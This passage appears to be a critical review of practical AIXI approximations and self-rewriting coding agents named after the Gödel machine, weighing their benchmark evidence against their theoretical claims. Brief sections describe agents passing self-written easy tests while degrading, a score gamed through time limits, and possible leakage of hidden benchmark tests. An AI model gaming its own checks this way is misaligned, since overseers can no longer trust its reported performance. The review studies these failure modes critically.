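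The theory helps only if the available predicates can describe the environment, in which case the mixture's reward predictions converge quickly on the truth. In the epidemic, the predicates were inadequate. The agent kept vaccinating people who already had the highest level of immunity, because it had no predicate for detecting that another dose was useless. Yang-Zhao and colleagues expected better domain knowledge to solve this. In a sequel, *Dynamic Knowledge Injection for AIXI Agents*, Yang-Zhao, Ng and Hutter let a human operator supply new candidate models while the agent is running. This is a practical way to repair a poor model class, but AIXI doesn't need it because its class contains every computable environment from the start.

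The 2022 paper calls its agent the richest direct approximation of AIXI to date and describes the results as "strong evidence" that AIXI can eventually lead to useful agents. It also states that whether a good practical approximation can be built "remains an open problem", a claim that is easier to support. The experiments are good evidence that a context-tree agent can handle a huge state space once designers have supplied suitable questions and a way to choose among them, but they provide much less evidence about AIXI, which has to find its own features.

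### Neural networks trained on random programs

In *Learning Universal Predictors* (2024), Grau-Moya and colleagues trained neural networks to imitate Solomonoff's predictor instead of designing features by hand. They generated random programs, ran them, and trained the networks to predict each program's output one symbol at a time.

This works in principle because random programs appear in the training data in the proportions that Solomonoff's prior gives them. Suppose three quarters of the sampled outputs that begin with 0101 continue with 0 and the rest with 1. Under the usual training rule, the network gets the lowest average penalty if it predicts 0 with probability 3/4, which is also the prediction of a Bayesian mixture over the same programs. With enough training and a large enough network, its predictions should approach those of the mixture, even though it never lists the programs.

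The programs can run for only a limited number of steps, so the target is a bounded version of Solomonoff's mixture. Most long programs are never sampled, as in Pankov's method, so the network must rely on what it has learned from other programs to predict their output. AIXI also chooses actions, which a trained predictor does not do, so an agent that used one would still need a way to plan.

Sterkenburg doubts that "approximating" Solomonoff's predictor means much. He argues that for any computable predictor, we can choose a universal machine and a limit on computation so that the bounded mixture contains only that predictor. Even a program that gives every bit a probability of one half would then count as an approximation. Two approximations also need not agree in the long run, even on data from a computable source, because neither has the universal reliability that made Solomonoff's predictor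 attractive.

This objection is strongest when someone chooses the machine to fit an existing predictor. If researchers fix the machine and the limits before training, the bounded mixture becomes a definite target, and they can measure how closely a network matches it. A close match would show that the network has learned that mixture well, but it would not make the network universal.

Claims about ordinary neural networks are harder to test, since nobody trained them to match a stated mixture. Sterkenburg discusses a 2025 study in which Mingard and colleagues set a network's weights at random and recorded which logical functions it computed. Functions with short descriptions came up far more often, roughly in line with a prior of 2<sup>−K̃</sup>, where K̃ is a complexity measure based on Lempel–Ziv compression. Mingard and colleagues noted a "qualitative similarity" to Solomonoff induction.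 Sterkenburg accepts that the finding may be important but sees little use in calling this prior a stand-in for a universal one. Every computable predictor favors some patterns over others, and the useful question is which data suit this preference.

The same applies to the idea that the transformers behind language models approximate Solomonoff induction. Good predictions on many kinds of data would be evidence that a model has a broad and useful inductive bias, but would not show that it has Solomonoff's guarantee, which no computable predictor can have.

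### Universal agents without planning

Other recent work removes AIXI's search through possible futures. Catt and colleagues proposed the first such agent, Self-AIXI, in 2023. It learns a mixture over environments and a mixture over policies, and uses the second to predict its own future actions. For each available action, it estimates the reward that would follow if it then behaved as predicted, and it takes the action with the highest estimate. *Limit-Computable Grains of Truth for Arbitrary Computable Extensive-Form (Un)Known Games* (2025) compares this with the common practice of training a model on tree search results to guide later searches. Self-AIXI takes that practice to its extreme by dropping the search.

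The agent has to be able to predict itself, which is difficult because its class of policies must include its own policy, and that policy depends on a mixture over the whole class. Theorists call this the grain of truth problem. The 2025 paper handles it with a reflective oracle, a hypothetical device that answers questions about programs that can consult the same device. The oracle answers at random where a definite answer would lead to a contradiction. The theorems depend on this oracle, but a programmer can't simply call it in code.

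*Universal AI maximizes Variational Empowerment* (2025) adds a penalty to Self-AIXI for differences between the optimal policy and the agent's model of itself. It relies on the earlier result that Self-AIXI eventually does as well as AIXI under suitable assumptions. Kim and Lee (2026), in *A Model-Free Universal AI*, consider some of those assumptions unjustified. They prove a similar result without the disputed assumptions for a version that sometimes acts at random, but it guarantees only performance within a small margin of the best possible.

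The paper's main contribution is AIQI, a new agent that has no model of the environment. It predicts only its own return, the discounted reward over the next H cycles, for each action it could take now. It usually takes the action with the highest predicted return, but with a small fixed probability τ it picks an action at random.

AIQI learns from the returns that followed its earlier actions, but it knows each return only after H cycles. It therefore keeps N separate predictors, where N is at least H. Each predictor uses a copy of the history in which the return appears only at every N-th cycle, so the agent knows all the earlier returns in that copy by the time the predictor makes its next forecast.

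Kim and Lee prove that AIQI's expected return eventually stays within any chosen margin ε of the optimum if its predictors satisfy a grain of truth condition. AIXI does not have this property for small margins, because a deterministic agent can stop exploring too early. *Embedded Universal Predictive Intelligence* (2025) describes an extreme case, the "dogmatic prior", under which AIXI is nearly certain that it will never receive reward again if it departs from some arbitrary policy, so it may never try anything else. An agent forced to act at random occasionally would discover that this belief is false.

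Unlike AIXI, AIQI is not self-optimizing, meaning that it can fail to learn the best policy from somebody else's experience. Kim and Lee prove this with an example similar to the following. Suppose AIQI watches another player choose between a safe option worth 0.2 and a difficult sequence worth 1. The player completes the sequence only 10% of the time, so starting it earns 0.1 on average. AIQI learns these averages and picks the safe option, even if it could easily complete the sequence itself. An agent with a model of the environment could work out that taking every correct step leads to the full reward.

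They also ran a version called AIQI-CTW, which uses context trees as its predictors, on three of the games from the MC-AIXI-CTW experiments. It earned more reward than MC-AIXI-CTW in the same computing time on all three, mainly because it needs no tree search. But MC-AIXI-CTW had far less search and experience than Veness and colleagues had reported it needed for optimal play:

| Game | Simulations per move: needed in 2010 | Used in 2026 | Cycles: needed in 2010 | Used in 2026 |
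|---|---|---|---|---|
| Biased rock-paper-scissors | 10,000 | 200 | 1,000,000 | 10,000 |
| Kuhn poker | 3,000 | 200 | 5,000,000 | 10,000 |
| 4 × 4 Grid | 1,000 | 40 | 25,000 | 10,000 |

AIQI-CTW ran for 100,000 cycles on each game. In rock-paper-scissors, MC-AIXI-CTW's exploration schedule also made at least 95% of its moves random for the first half of its short run. Kim and Lee shortened the runs to save time, and they acknowledge that MC-AIXI-CTW can play optimally with orders of magnitude more computation. The experiment is good evidence that AIQI-CTW is better with limited computation, but it does not show which agent would eventually play better.

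The optimality theorem doesn't cover these runs either. If future rewards lose 1% of their value per cycle and the agent is to come within 0.1 of the best return on a scale from 0 to 1, the theorem requires a return horizon of 917 cycles, at least 1,307 predictors, 10,000 possible values for the return, and random actions on at most 0.01% of moves. In the experiments, the horizon and the number of predictors were between 2 and 12, the return had 9 or 13 possible values, and the agent acted at random at least 1% of the time.

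## Self-rewriting agents named after the Gödel machine, 2024–2026

Starting in 2024, researchers named a new kind of program after the Gödel machine. These programs use a large language model to rewrite their own scaffold, meaning the prompts, tools and control flow that make the model act as an agent. The edited agent then takes a benchmark test, and its score replaces the proof that the original Gödel machine required before rewriting itself.

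These agents use language models to propose edits and test the results on sample tasks, which avoids most of the problems that stopped earlier attempts. Steunebrink's Sleight let a program edit itself but had no source of useful edits, whereas language models readily suggest plausible ones. Researchers don't have to write axioms about the machine, and Löb's theorem is not an obstacle because the system doesn't prove anything. But the global optimality theorem covers only rewrites that have a proof, so it does not apply to these systems. The evidence for their rewrites is a score on a sample of tasks, and its reliability depends on how many tasks there were and how the researchers picked the winner.

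### Gödel Agent

*Gödel Agent* (Yin, Wang and colleagues, 2024) lets a language model edit a Python program while it runs. The agent can read its own code in memory, test its current method on sample problems, call its improvement routine again, or replace any function, including that routine.

Gödel Agent started each task with a prompt asking the model to reason step by step. On math problems in several languages, this prompt scored 28.0% with GPT-3.5, and the agent's final method scored 64.2%. Meta Agent Search, an earlier method with a fixed improvement routine, scored 53.4%. On three other benchmarks, Gödel Agent led Meta Agent Search by only 0.3 to 1.5 points, with overlapping error margins.

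Without restrictions, Gödel Agent scored 90.6% on the math problems, but Yin and colleagues found that its gains came mainly from asking stronger models such as GPT-4o for help. In the Game of 24, a number puzzle, it stopped using the language model after six failed attempts and wrote an ordinary search program, which solved every puzzle. Both are sensible ways to raise a score, but gains from a stronger model's help are weak evidence of the agent's skill at redesigning itself.

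Performance fell temporarily in 92 of 100 trials on the math problems, and 14 trials ended with a worse method than the starting prompt. Four trials stopped unexpectedly, typically because the agent had broken its own improvement routine.

Yin and colleagues accurately describe their agent as "inspired by" the Gödel machine, but their claim that the original was "proven to be able to find the global optimal solutions" is too strong. The theorem doesn't guarantee that the machine will find any rewrite.

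### How the Darwin Gödel Machine works

The best-known of these systems is the Darwin Gödel Machine (DGM), which Zhang, Hu and colleagues (2025) present in *Darwin Gödel Machine*. It keeps an archive of coding agents that begins with a single one. That agent could run shell commands and view or overwrite whole files, and little else. Each iteration has four steps:

1. Choose a parent from the archive.
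2. Show a separate model, OpenAI's o1, the log of a task the parent failed, and ask it for one general improvement.
3. Have the parent make this improvement in its own code, which produces a child.
4. Test the child on a coding benchmark, and add it to the archive if it runs and can still edit code.

The chance of choosing an agent as a parent is proportional to

$$\frac{1}{1+e^{-10(\alpha-0.5)}}\cdot\frac{1}{1+n}$$

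where α is the share of tasks it solved and n is the number of its working children. An agent that solves 50% of its tasks and has no children gets a weight of 0.5, while one that solves 20% gets 0.047. Once the better agent has nine working children, its weight drops to 0.05 and the two are about equally likely. Every agent short of a perfect score keeps some chance of being chosen.

Zhang and colleagues write that the DGM "empirically validates each change", but a child can enter the archive without beating its parent. The archive therefore has no counterpart to the Gödel machine's target theorem. Twice on the way to the best agent, a child scored lower than its parent but later had better descendants.

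The DGM also rewrites less of itself than the 2003 design allows. The weights of its language models never change, and the agents cannot alter the archive or the rule for choosing parents.

### What the Darwin Gödel Machine achieved

Zhang and colleagues ran the system for 80 iterations each on SWE-bench Verified, a benchmark of real problems reported in open-source Python projects, and Polyglot, a benchmark of programming exercises in several languages. They also ran versions of the system with one part removed or changed.

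| Version | SWE-bench | Polyglot subset |
|---|---|---|
| Starting agent | 20.0% | 14.0% |
| Full DGM | 50.0% | 38.0% |
| Always modifies the best agent so far | 39.7% | 30.0% |
| Starting agent writes every edit | 39.0% | 28.0% |
| Keeps only the latest working agent | 23.0% | 14.0% |

The improvements were practical. Agents learned to view part of a file and replace a single passage, make several attempts at a task, and have a model pick the best one. One change made the agent try again if its solution was empty or altered only test files. Zhang and colleagues had deliberately kept the starting agent simple, which left many such improvements to find.

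The fourth row, the most informative about self-improvement, shows a version in which the starting agent wrote all the edits, so gains in coding ability never improved the editing. This version still gained 19 points on SWE-bench, compared with 30 for the full system. Removing the archive reduced the gain further, to 3 points.

### The tasks and runs behind the scores

Testing was expensive, so the DGM tested agents in stages. On SWE-bench, each agent first got 10 tasks, and those that could still edit code got 50 more. An agent that solved over 40% of these 60 and ranked in the top two moved on to a set of 200. The full benchmark has 500 tasks from a range of projects, but 35 of the 60 tasks came from the web framework Django and the other 25 from the documentation tool Sphinx. The set of 200 added only one project, Astropy.

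If an agent has a 50% chance of solving each of 60 independent tasks, the standard error of its score is

$$\sqrt{\frac{0.5\times0.5}{60}}\approx 0.065$$

or about 6.5 percentage points. Its score will fall more than 6.5 points from the true value about a third of the time. With 200 tasks, the standard error is about 3.5 points.

A rise from 20% to 50% is much too large to be an accident of this kind. The 11-point gap between the full DGM and the version in which the starting agent wrote every edit is less certain, because it is only about twice its standard error if both scores come from 200 tasks. That calculation also leaves out variation between runs of the whole search. The 50.0% comes from a single run on SWE-bench, which took about two weeks and cost about $22,000. On Polyglot, where testing was far cheaper, Zhang and colleagues ran the DGM three times and got an average score of 40.7%,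 with a standard deviation of 2.3 points.

Picking the highest score from many agents also tends to overstate how good the winner is. Suppose 20 agents all have a true success rate of 50%, and each attempts a different set of 60 tasks. The highest score will be about 62% on average, by luck alone. Chance differences are usually smaller when the agents all attempt the same tasks, but the winner's score is still likely to be too high.

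The Polyglot results are consistent with such an effect. The best agent scored 38.0% on the 50 tasks used during the search, but 30.7% on the whole benchmark. The starting agent scored about the same on both (14.0% and 14.2%), so the improvement was 24 points on the subset and 16.5 on the full benchmark.

Zhang and colleagues also tested whether the improvements carried over to other benchmarks and language models. The best SWE-bench agent scored 28.9% on Polyglot, nearly as much as the agent that had evolved on Polyglot. When they replaced its language model with the newer Claude 3.7 Sonnet, it solved 59.5% of the SWE-bench tasks, compared with 19.0% for the starting agent with the same model. These results are good evidence that the agent became more capable in general. However, the best Polyglot agent outscored the starting agent by only 1.3 points when both used Claude 3.5 Sonnet and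 1.2 points when both used Claude 3.7 Sonnet.

The transfer tests are especially important because o1 saw the benchmark's hidden tests when it suggested improvements on SWE-bench. An agent's new code could in principle have contained the answers. Zhang and colleagues inspected the changes by hand and found no sign of this.

On the same 200 tasks, OpenHands, an open-source agent designed by people, scored 51.0%, so the DGM came close to a good human design despite starting from a very simple agent.

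### The theorem behind the Huxley-Gödel Machine

The DGM relies on the assumption that an agent with a higher coding score is also better at improving itself. Wang, Piękos, Schmidhuber and colleagues (2026) question this in *Huxley-Gödel Machine*. They judge an agent by its clade, a term from biology for an ancestor and all its descendants. An agent with a mediocre score may be worth modifying if its descendants do well.

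They define an agent's clade-metaproductivity, or CMP, as the expected quality of the best agent in its clade when the search ends. If the search returns the agent with the highest true utility, this is

$$CMP(T,a)=\mathbb{E}\Big[\max_{a'\in C(T_B,a)}U(a')\Big]$$

where T is the present tree of agents, a is the agent in question, T<sub>B</sub> is the tree once the budget has run out, C is the clade of a in that tree, and U is an agent's true success rate on the tasks.

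Their theorem states that, under the assumptions in the table, access to the true CMP is enough to implement a Gödel machine. The right-hand column compares those assumptions with the experiments.

| Assumption | In the experiments |
|---|---|
| Only the quality of the final agent counts | True by design |
| Repeating a test does not change its expected result | Roughly true, since the test environment is reset |
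| The budget is finite and known | True, at 800 task evaluations in the main comparison |
| The machine knows the utility function completely | False, since the system has to estimate success rates from tests |
| Proofs use none of the budget | There are no proofs, and collecting evidence uses up the budget |
| Each self-modification costs exactly one unit, and nothing else has a cost | False, since the budget counts evaluations and modifications vary in length |

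The proof is short, and Wang and colleagues call it "a simple observation". In this simplified setting, the machine must choose whether to modify a parent or its child next. The true CMP gives the expected final result of each choice, so the machine picks the one with the higher CMP and keeps the parent if they are equal.

The theorem is correct, but it assumes an oracle that reveals the long-run result of every choice, which makes the hardest part of the Gödel machine, the proof searcher, unnecessary. Wang and colleagues define the Gödel machine as an optimal decision-maker in this setting, but the 2003 machine acts only on improvements it can prove, so it may pass over a better child that the oracle would identify.

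### What happens when the quantity is only estimated

The Huxley-Gödel Machine (HGM) estimates CMP by pooling all the test results in a clade:

$$\widehat{CMP}(a)=\frac{\text{tasks solved in the clade}}{\text{tasks attempted in the clade}}$$

The estimate averages over agents that already exist, whereas the true CMP depends on the best agent that will exist at the end. Suppose one clade contains two agents with success rates of 70% and 30%, and another contains two with 55%. With equal testing, the estimate is higher for the second clade (55% versus 50%), although the first contains the best agent. HGM reduces this problem by testing promising agents more often, so that they count for more in the average.

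HGM chooses which agent to modify by drawing a random number for each one from a distribution centered near its estimate, then taking the agent with the highest number. The distribution is wider when there are fewer results, so agents with little-tested clades are sometimes chosen. A separate rule makes the number of agents grow roughly as the number of evaluations to the power 0.6, which gives about 55 agents after 800 evaluations, or about 15 tasks per agent on average.

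The case for HGM depends on its results, because the theorem does not show how close HGM comes to a Gödel machine. The theorem does not bound the harm caused by errors in the estimate. It also describes a machine that only chooses between a parent and its latest child, while HGM can return to any agent in the tree.

Wang and colleagues first compared each method's ratings of agents with the best score later found among each agent's descendants. On the 60 SWE-bench tasks, the correlation was 0.78 for HGM and 0.29 for the DGM when agents with more evaluations counted for more, and 0.51 and 0.41 when all agents counted equally. They left out the branch that contained the best descendant, so HGM's estimate did not include the result it had to predict. But they calculated these figures after the search had ended, when HGM could use results from the other descendants. Early in a search, when an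 agent has no descendants, HGM can rate it only by its own score, as the DGM does.

They then ran HGM, the DGM and the Self-Improving Coding Agent (SICA), which always modifies the best agent so far, from the same starting agent:

| Method | 60 SWE-bench tasks | Polyglot | Processor hours on SWE-bench |
|---|---|---|---|
| Starting agent | 40.0% | 20.3% | |
| SICA | 50.0% | 25.4% | stopped by repeated errors |
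| DGM | 53.3% | 27.1% | 1,231 |
| HGM | 56.7% | 30.5% | 517 |

On SWE-bench, HGM's best agent solved 34 tasks and the DGM's solved 32. Each score has a standard error of about 6.5 percentage points, so a two-task lead is weak evidence of a better search. HGM's reduction in processor time is much clearer, and probably comes largely from running modifications and tests in parallel.

A larger run used all 500 SWE-bench tasks and 8,000 evaluations. The success rate rose from 53.2% to 61.4%, a gain of 41 tasks. On 207 tasks from a related benchmark that HGM had not used, the starting agent solved 72 and the new agent solved 83. SWE-agent, a leading system designed by people, solved 82 with the same model, GPT-5 mini. The term "human-level" in the paper's title describes this result fairly if it refers to designing a scaffold for a given model, not to software engineering in general.

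### Statistical Gödel Machines

*Statistical Gödel Machines* (Wu, Yin and colleagues, 2025) limits the risk of adopting useless edits that look good by chance, which neither the DGM nor HGM does. Its system adopts an edit only if the new version passes a statistical test against the current one. Each test has its own allowed probability of error, and these probabilities add up to no more than a fixed limit δ, however long the system runs.

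One way to divide the limit is to give the k-th test an error probability of

$$\alpha_k=\frac{\delta}{k(k+1)}$$

With δ = 5%, the first test is allowed a 2.5% chance of adopting a wrong edit, the second about 0.8% and the tenth about 0.05%. The probability of at least one wrong adoption is no greater than the sum of these chances, which never exceeds 5%, so there is at least a 95% chance that every adopted edit is a real improvement. An edit that makes no difference counts as wrong.

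The guarantee requires the system to fix the new version, the scoring rule and the allowed error before it sees the test results, and then to draw test cases at random. Failed tests also use up their share of the budget. The results that suggested an edit are not a valid test of it.

When the number of test cases is fixed, Wu and colleagues compare two versions using only the cases that one gets right and the other gets wrong. If the versions are equally good, each is equally likely to win any such case. With 10 such cases in the first test, the new version must win at least 9, because the chance of doing so by luck is about 1.1%, while the chance of winning at least 8 is 5.5%. HGM's two-task lead over the DGM could not pass such a test. Even if the agents disagreed on only two tasks, HGM would win both by luck with probability 1/4.

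Reliable evidence of a small improvement requires many test cases. A general formula from Wu and colleagues gives about 8,100 cases as sufficient for an 80% chance of accepting a real 5-point improvement in the first test, and about 13,000 in the tenth. More sensitive tests can need far fewer, but 60 tasks would rarely be enough for an improvement this small.

Careless testing also carries a large risk. In a simulated task of choosing settings for numerical integration, Wu and colleagues tried a rule that adopted any change that looked better in eight comparisons. In 76.5% of the 40-round runs, the rule adopted at least one change that was not an improvement. In a short demonstration with an image classifier, their own method accepted one update and rejected the next.

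Wu and colleagues say that this is weaker than the 2003 guarantee. The test compares two versions on one chosen measure, without considering everything the system might do later. It does not ensure that the system will find an improvement. The system also cannot rewrite the part that runs the tests. Wu and colleagues credit 2021 work by Feng and colleagues on approving changes to medical prediction software.

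A rule that accepts only proven gains also conflicts with the DGM's approach, which benefited from keeping agents that scored lower than their parents. A designer could combine the two by searching freely and requiring a statistical test only before deploying an agent.

### Agents that write proofs in Lean

Lean is a programming language whose checker accepts a mathematical proof only if every step is valid. Li, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Self-Modifying Lean Proof Agents with Verifier-Grounded Benchmark Coevolution*, built agents that write Lean proofs and rewrite their own code. Lean checks only the mathematics, so the system is not as close to a Gödel machine as its use of proofs suggests. It scores a rewrite by how many problems the new agent solves, much as the DGM does.

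Lean makes an agent's score hard to fake, because a fixed program outside the agent's control rechecks every proof and rejects placeholders and substituted theorems. Neither the agents nor the researchers tried to prove that an edit raises expected performance.

The starting agent made a single attempt at each proof and solved 12.7% of the 244 problems reserved for testing. After 15 rounds of evolution, the best agent solved 45.1%. Most of this gain came early, since an agent from the second round already solved 38.9%. The successful agents ran their proofs through Lean, read the error messages and tried again, and many checked that the theorems they cited existed. Agents that split a proof into parts usually failed to combine them.

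During this run, the training problems became harder as the agents improved. A second run with fixed problems reached only 32.0%. Li and colleagues see this as evidence for changing the problems, but they ran each version only once. They also tested nine agents from the first run and two from the second, so the first run had more chances at a high score. Goedel-Architect, a system designed by people, had solved 99.2% of the same test problems with a different model.

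### An equivalence with the Gödel machine

Zhang, Yuan and Zhang (2026) claim a much closer link to the Gödel machine in *Self-Referential Introspection in Large Language Models*. They describe a program that contains a description of its own code, simulates itself, evaluates the result and writes a successor. They state in the abstract that such programs are equivalent to the Gödel machine and share its optimality guarantee.

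The program is equivalent to a Gödel machine only after two of its parts are replaced. The new evaluator accepts a change only if there is a valid proof of the Gödel machine's target theorem, and the Gödel machine's proof searcher proposes the changes. The program also receives the same kinds of axioms and the same utility function. It then makes the same rewrites as a Gödel machine because it finds and accepts them by the same rule.

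This correctly expresses the 2003 design in a different architecture, but it doesn't make the design easier to build, and it doesn't apply to the language-model agents. Zhang, Yuan and Zhang write that practical systems have "abandoned" the original's guarantees, and they find no evidence that current language models have the full access to themselves that the construction requires.

### What no automatic check can guarantee

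In *The Self-Improvement Problem*, Moser, Frolov and colleagues (2026) study the limits of automatic checks on rewrites. They call a check sound if it accepts only real improvements, and complete if it accepts all of them. A check can easily have one of these properties, since rejecting every rewrite makes it sound and accepting every rewrite makes it complete. But they prove that if the agents can be arbitrary programs, no check that always reaches a decision can be both.

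The proof constructs a candidate that defeats the check. Suppose the current agent fails at some task. The candidate runs the check on itself, then fails the task if the check accepts it and succeeds if the check rejects it, so either decision is wrong. Even a check that uses random numbers cannot be right at least two thirds of the time on every input. No program can always find even one improvement whenever a proposal mechanism offers any.

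By this standard, the Gödel machine is sound if its axioms are true, but it misses infinitely many improvements. A computer could in principle list everything a fixed set of axioms can prove, but not all true improvements, because listing those would require recognizing every program that runs forever without solving the task.

Moser and colleagues also show that the first result no longer holds if the check tests a limited number of candidates and stops each after T steps. The check can then find every improvement in the time-limited score. The candidate from the proof no longer works because it would have to run the whole check inside itself, which would exceed its time limit. The DGM and HGM work under limits of this kind.

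But the limited score may not measure what the designer wants. Moser and colleagues give an example with 20 tasks. The first agent solves all of them, but always just after the time limit, so it scores 0. Each new version solves one more task within the limit and gives up on another. After ten updates the score is 10, but the agent can solve only 10 of the tasks. Every update passes a perfectly reliable test of the measured score. Moser and colleagues suggest occasionally retesting with a longer limit, which would reveal the loss.

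*Self-Authored Verification Is Unreliable in Heuristic Self-Improving Agents*, a 2026 study of agents that write their own tests, concludes that reliable improvement needs a test that the agent cannot write, see or directly optimize. In the study, weaker agents often damaged a useful strategy while still passing their own easy tests. Stronger agents were more stable but could misjudge how they would do in changed conditions. The DGM's agents could not write their tests, but the model that proposed their edits could see the tests.

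*Verification and Self-Improvement in Agentic AI* (Lu, 2026) distinguishes finding solutions more efficiently from being able to solve new kinds of problems. In 36,864 paired trials with an agent that repairs small logical programs, changing the agent's permissions affected which tasks it could complete. Feedback about failed attempts did not, but it reduced the number of checks the agent needed.

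### Evidence as a substitute for proof

Zhang and colleagues call the DGM an "attempt to realize the long-held dream of creating a Gödel Machine" and say that it replaces proof with experiments. Later writers often shortened this account. *Hierarchical Self-Improvement* (2026) calls the DGM the first practical Gödel machine based on language models. It also describes the conditions of HGM's theorem as "reasonable assumptions", while the abstract by Wang and colleagues says only "certain assumptions". *Hyper Algorithm Design Agent* (2026) says a feasible Gödel machine "remained elusive" until powerful language-model agents arrived, which could suggest that one now exists.

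Some papers have been more careful. The survey *Self-Improvements in Modern Agentic Systems* (2026) describes Gödel Agent and the DGM as inspired by the Gödel machine. *Self-Aware Recursively Self-Improving Agents for Personal Singularity* (2026) points out that benchmark gains alone do not establish safety, generality or improvement on other kinds of tasks. New variants, including the *Mendel Gödel Machine* (2026), have kept the name.

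Benchmark scores have also continued to rise. *Recursive Self-Improvement on a Budget* (2026) cites a system by Liu and colleagues that scored 78.3% on HGM's 60 SWE-bench tasks, 22 points higher than HGM. That system uses a newer language model, so the increase does not show how much the method of self-improvement contributed.

The argument for relying on evidence rather than proof is strong in this setting. Zhang and colleagues give the example of adding a testing tool to a coding agent. The tool might help, or it might confuse the model in projects with a different set-up, and nobody has a theory of language models from which to prove the outcome. Trying the tool is easier and more informative. Wu and colleagues likewise think the main obstacle to proof is the difficulty of modeling complex learning systems, not randomness.

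Testing also lets a system benefit from changes that work for reasons nobody understands, which a Gödel machine would have to reject. The DGM's gains on tasks and models it had not trained on are better evidence of usefulness than any Gödel machine project had produced. But *Recursive Self-Improvement in AI* (2026), a survey of 1,250 papers, concludes that self-improvement is "only as real as its verification". The DGM and HGM verify their changes with coding tests, most of which use a few hundred tasks or fewer.

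## How to judge a claim that an ideal agent has been implemented

The Darwin Gödel Machine and the Huxley-Gödel Machine prove nothing about their rewrites, but their names lead readers to expect a proof or at least a guarantee. AI researchers have warned about such names since the 1970s, advising readers to set the name aside and look at what the code does. Judging an implementation of an ideal agent also requires checking which of the agent's theorems still apply.

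### Names that promise more than the code does

McDermott (1976), in *Artificial intelligence meets natural stupidity*, criticized programmers who label parts of their code with words like UNDERSTAND or GOAL, labels he called "wishful mnemonics". In a passage quoted in *Why AI is Harder Than We Think* (2021), he told such a programmer to rename the main loop "G0034" and see whether anyone still believes it implements some part of understanding.

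C2 Wiki's *General Problem Solver* quotes another of McDermott's examples, the early program of that name by Allen Newell and Herbert Simon. By 1976, McDermott considered it a particularly stupid way to solve puzzles, and he thought "Local-Feature-Guided Network Searcher" would have been a better name.

The same test works on the programs in this field. MC-AIXI-CTW can be described as a context-tree predictor with sampled search, and the Darwin Gödel Machine as an archive of coding agents that edit their own scaffolds and are tested. These descriptions leave out only the suggestion of optimality, which needs separate support. OOPS is a harder case because the "optimal" in its name refers to a real theorem. The theorem is about how the search divides its time, but many readers will take "optimal" to mean that no method could be faster.

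Another part of McDermott's paper is headed "Only a Preliminary Version of the Program was Actually Implemented". Paine (2009) summarizes it in *Artificial Intelligence Meets Natural Stupidity*, saying that a researcher finds the faults of version I and then acts as though version II already existed, which discourages other people from doing the work. Steunebrink and Schmidhuber's 2011 title, *A Family of Gödel Machine Implementations*, carried the same risk, since at least one blogger took the machine for a finished tool.

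In *Troubling Trends in Machine Learning Scholarship*, Lipton and Steinhardt (2018) warn against "mathiness", which is writing that mixes formal and informal claims without making clear how they are related. One form is the spurious theorem, which lends authority to an experiment without supporting the paper's main claim. Their examples include the paper that introduced Adam, a popular method for training neural networks. It was mainly about non-convex problems, but its convergence theorem covered convex ones. Other researchers later found an error in the proof, though Adam's strong experimental results did not depend on the theorem.

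A correct theorem can have the same effect if its conditions don't hold in the experiments. The theorem behind the Huxley-Gödel Machine comes close to this because it assumes an oracle that the actual system lacks. Wang and colleagues do, however, list their assumptions. Lipton and Steinhardt stress that such a fault doesn't make a whole paper bad, and give examples from their own work.

### What runs, and which guarantee survives

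Judging the claim requires knowing which parts of the ideal agent the program executes and which its designers replaced. A proof of optimality usually depends on every part of the agent's definition, so it may no longer apply if even one part is replaced. MC-AIXI-CTW, for example, kept an exact Bayesian mixture, but the theorems that depend on planning to the end of the agent's life don't apply to it.

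A reader judging such a claim needs to know which theorem still holds and over what model class. The prediction bound for Bayesian mixtures guarantees good predictions only if the class contains a good model, so, as Veness and colleagues point out, if the mixture predicts poorly, the class contains no good model. The agent with logical features had this problem in the epidemic, where its predicates could not express that another vaccine dose was useless.

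Good test results do not replace a missing guarantee. In an example from *A Relative-Computability Theory of Self-Improving Agents* (Lu, 2026), a learner asks a teacher about the numbers 3, 5 and 6 and gets the answers 0, 1 and 1. Two rules fit these answers. One gives 1 when exactly one of the last two binary digits is 1, and the other gives the third binary digit from the right. The rules disagree about the number 1, so a learner that has passed all three tests may still have the wrong rule.

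Lu also tested when a learner can do without its teacher. One policy removed the teacher once the learner's predictions had stopped changing, and in one set of 600 trials it left 193 learners with error rates above the 2% target. Lu treats the practical success of self-modifying agents as a separate question for experiments. A high benchmark score can therefore be good evidence that an agent is useful without proving that it is correct.

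### What the designers supplied, and what caused the result

A program deserves credit only for what it had to find, not for what its designers supplied. With OOPS, a calculation from program probabilities suggests that the hand-written recursion instructions helped far more than the solution it had found earlier. Nobody can make a similar calculation for a language model, but running the same model with the starting scaffold gives a baseline.

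Supplying knowledge is acceptable in itself. As Sterkenburg emphasizes, every learning method that can run needs restrictive assumptions. The problem is crediting the theory with success that came from those assumptions.

*Does the part taken from the theory cause the result?* An ablation can help answer this, as can a comparison with a simple method given the same inputs. Lipton and Steinhardt describe a series of published gains in neural networks that seemed to come from new designs. Melis and colleagues later showed that the gains came from better tuning, and that a network type hardly modified since 1997 performed best when all the designs were tuned equally well. The epidemic experiment ablated the predicate selection but not the Bayesian mixture, so the mixture's contribution remained unknown.

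Lipton and Steinhardt concede that an ablation is neither necessary nor sufficient for understanding a method, and that it can take too much computing time. Testing the method under changed conditions and examining its errors can also help. The tasks matter too, because removing a part makes no difference on tasks that don't need it. Most of MC-AIXI-CTW's test problems, for example, don't need its tree search.

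### Computing power, repetition and failure

*Does performance rise with computing power, and how fast?* Ideal agents are defined without regard to how much computation they need, so their practical appeal depends on the hope that faster machines will bring programs closer to them. The rate matters because an algorithm can improve with every new computer and still never become useful. Schmidhuber makes a similar point about constant factors when he notes that the last runner in an Olympic 100-metre race is only a constant factor slower than the winner.

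In exact planning with two possible actions and two possible perceptions per cycle, a thousandfold increase in computing power lets an agent look about five cycles further ahead, because 4<sup>5</sup> is 1,024. In Pac-Man, with 26 bits per cycle, looking one more cycle ahead takes 67 million times as much computation. Sampling avoids most of this computation if the model predicts well, but the benefit of more computing power then depends on how much each additional batch of simulations improves play.

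A claim is more convincing if others can repeat the result on tasks the designers did not choose. Designers usually develop a program on problems where it makes progress, and their settings may suit those problems unusually well. The Darwin Gödel Machine's best Polyglot agent, for instance, did worse on the full benchmark than on the tasks used in the search.

An independent test can also measure less than its name suggests. *Why AI is Harder Than We Think* extends McDermott's criticism to benchmarks named after the skills researchers hope they measure. Lipton and Steinhardt cite a study of a reading comprehension test where a single sentence was enough to answer 73% of the questions. Simple models beat more complicated ones on that test. The same caution applies to the Algorithmic Intelligence Quotient because many of its test environments were very short programs.

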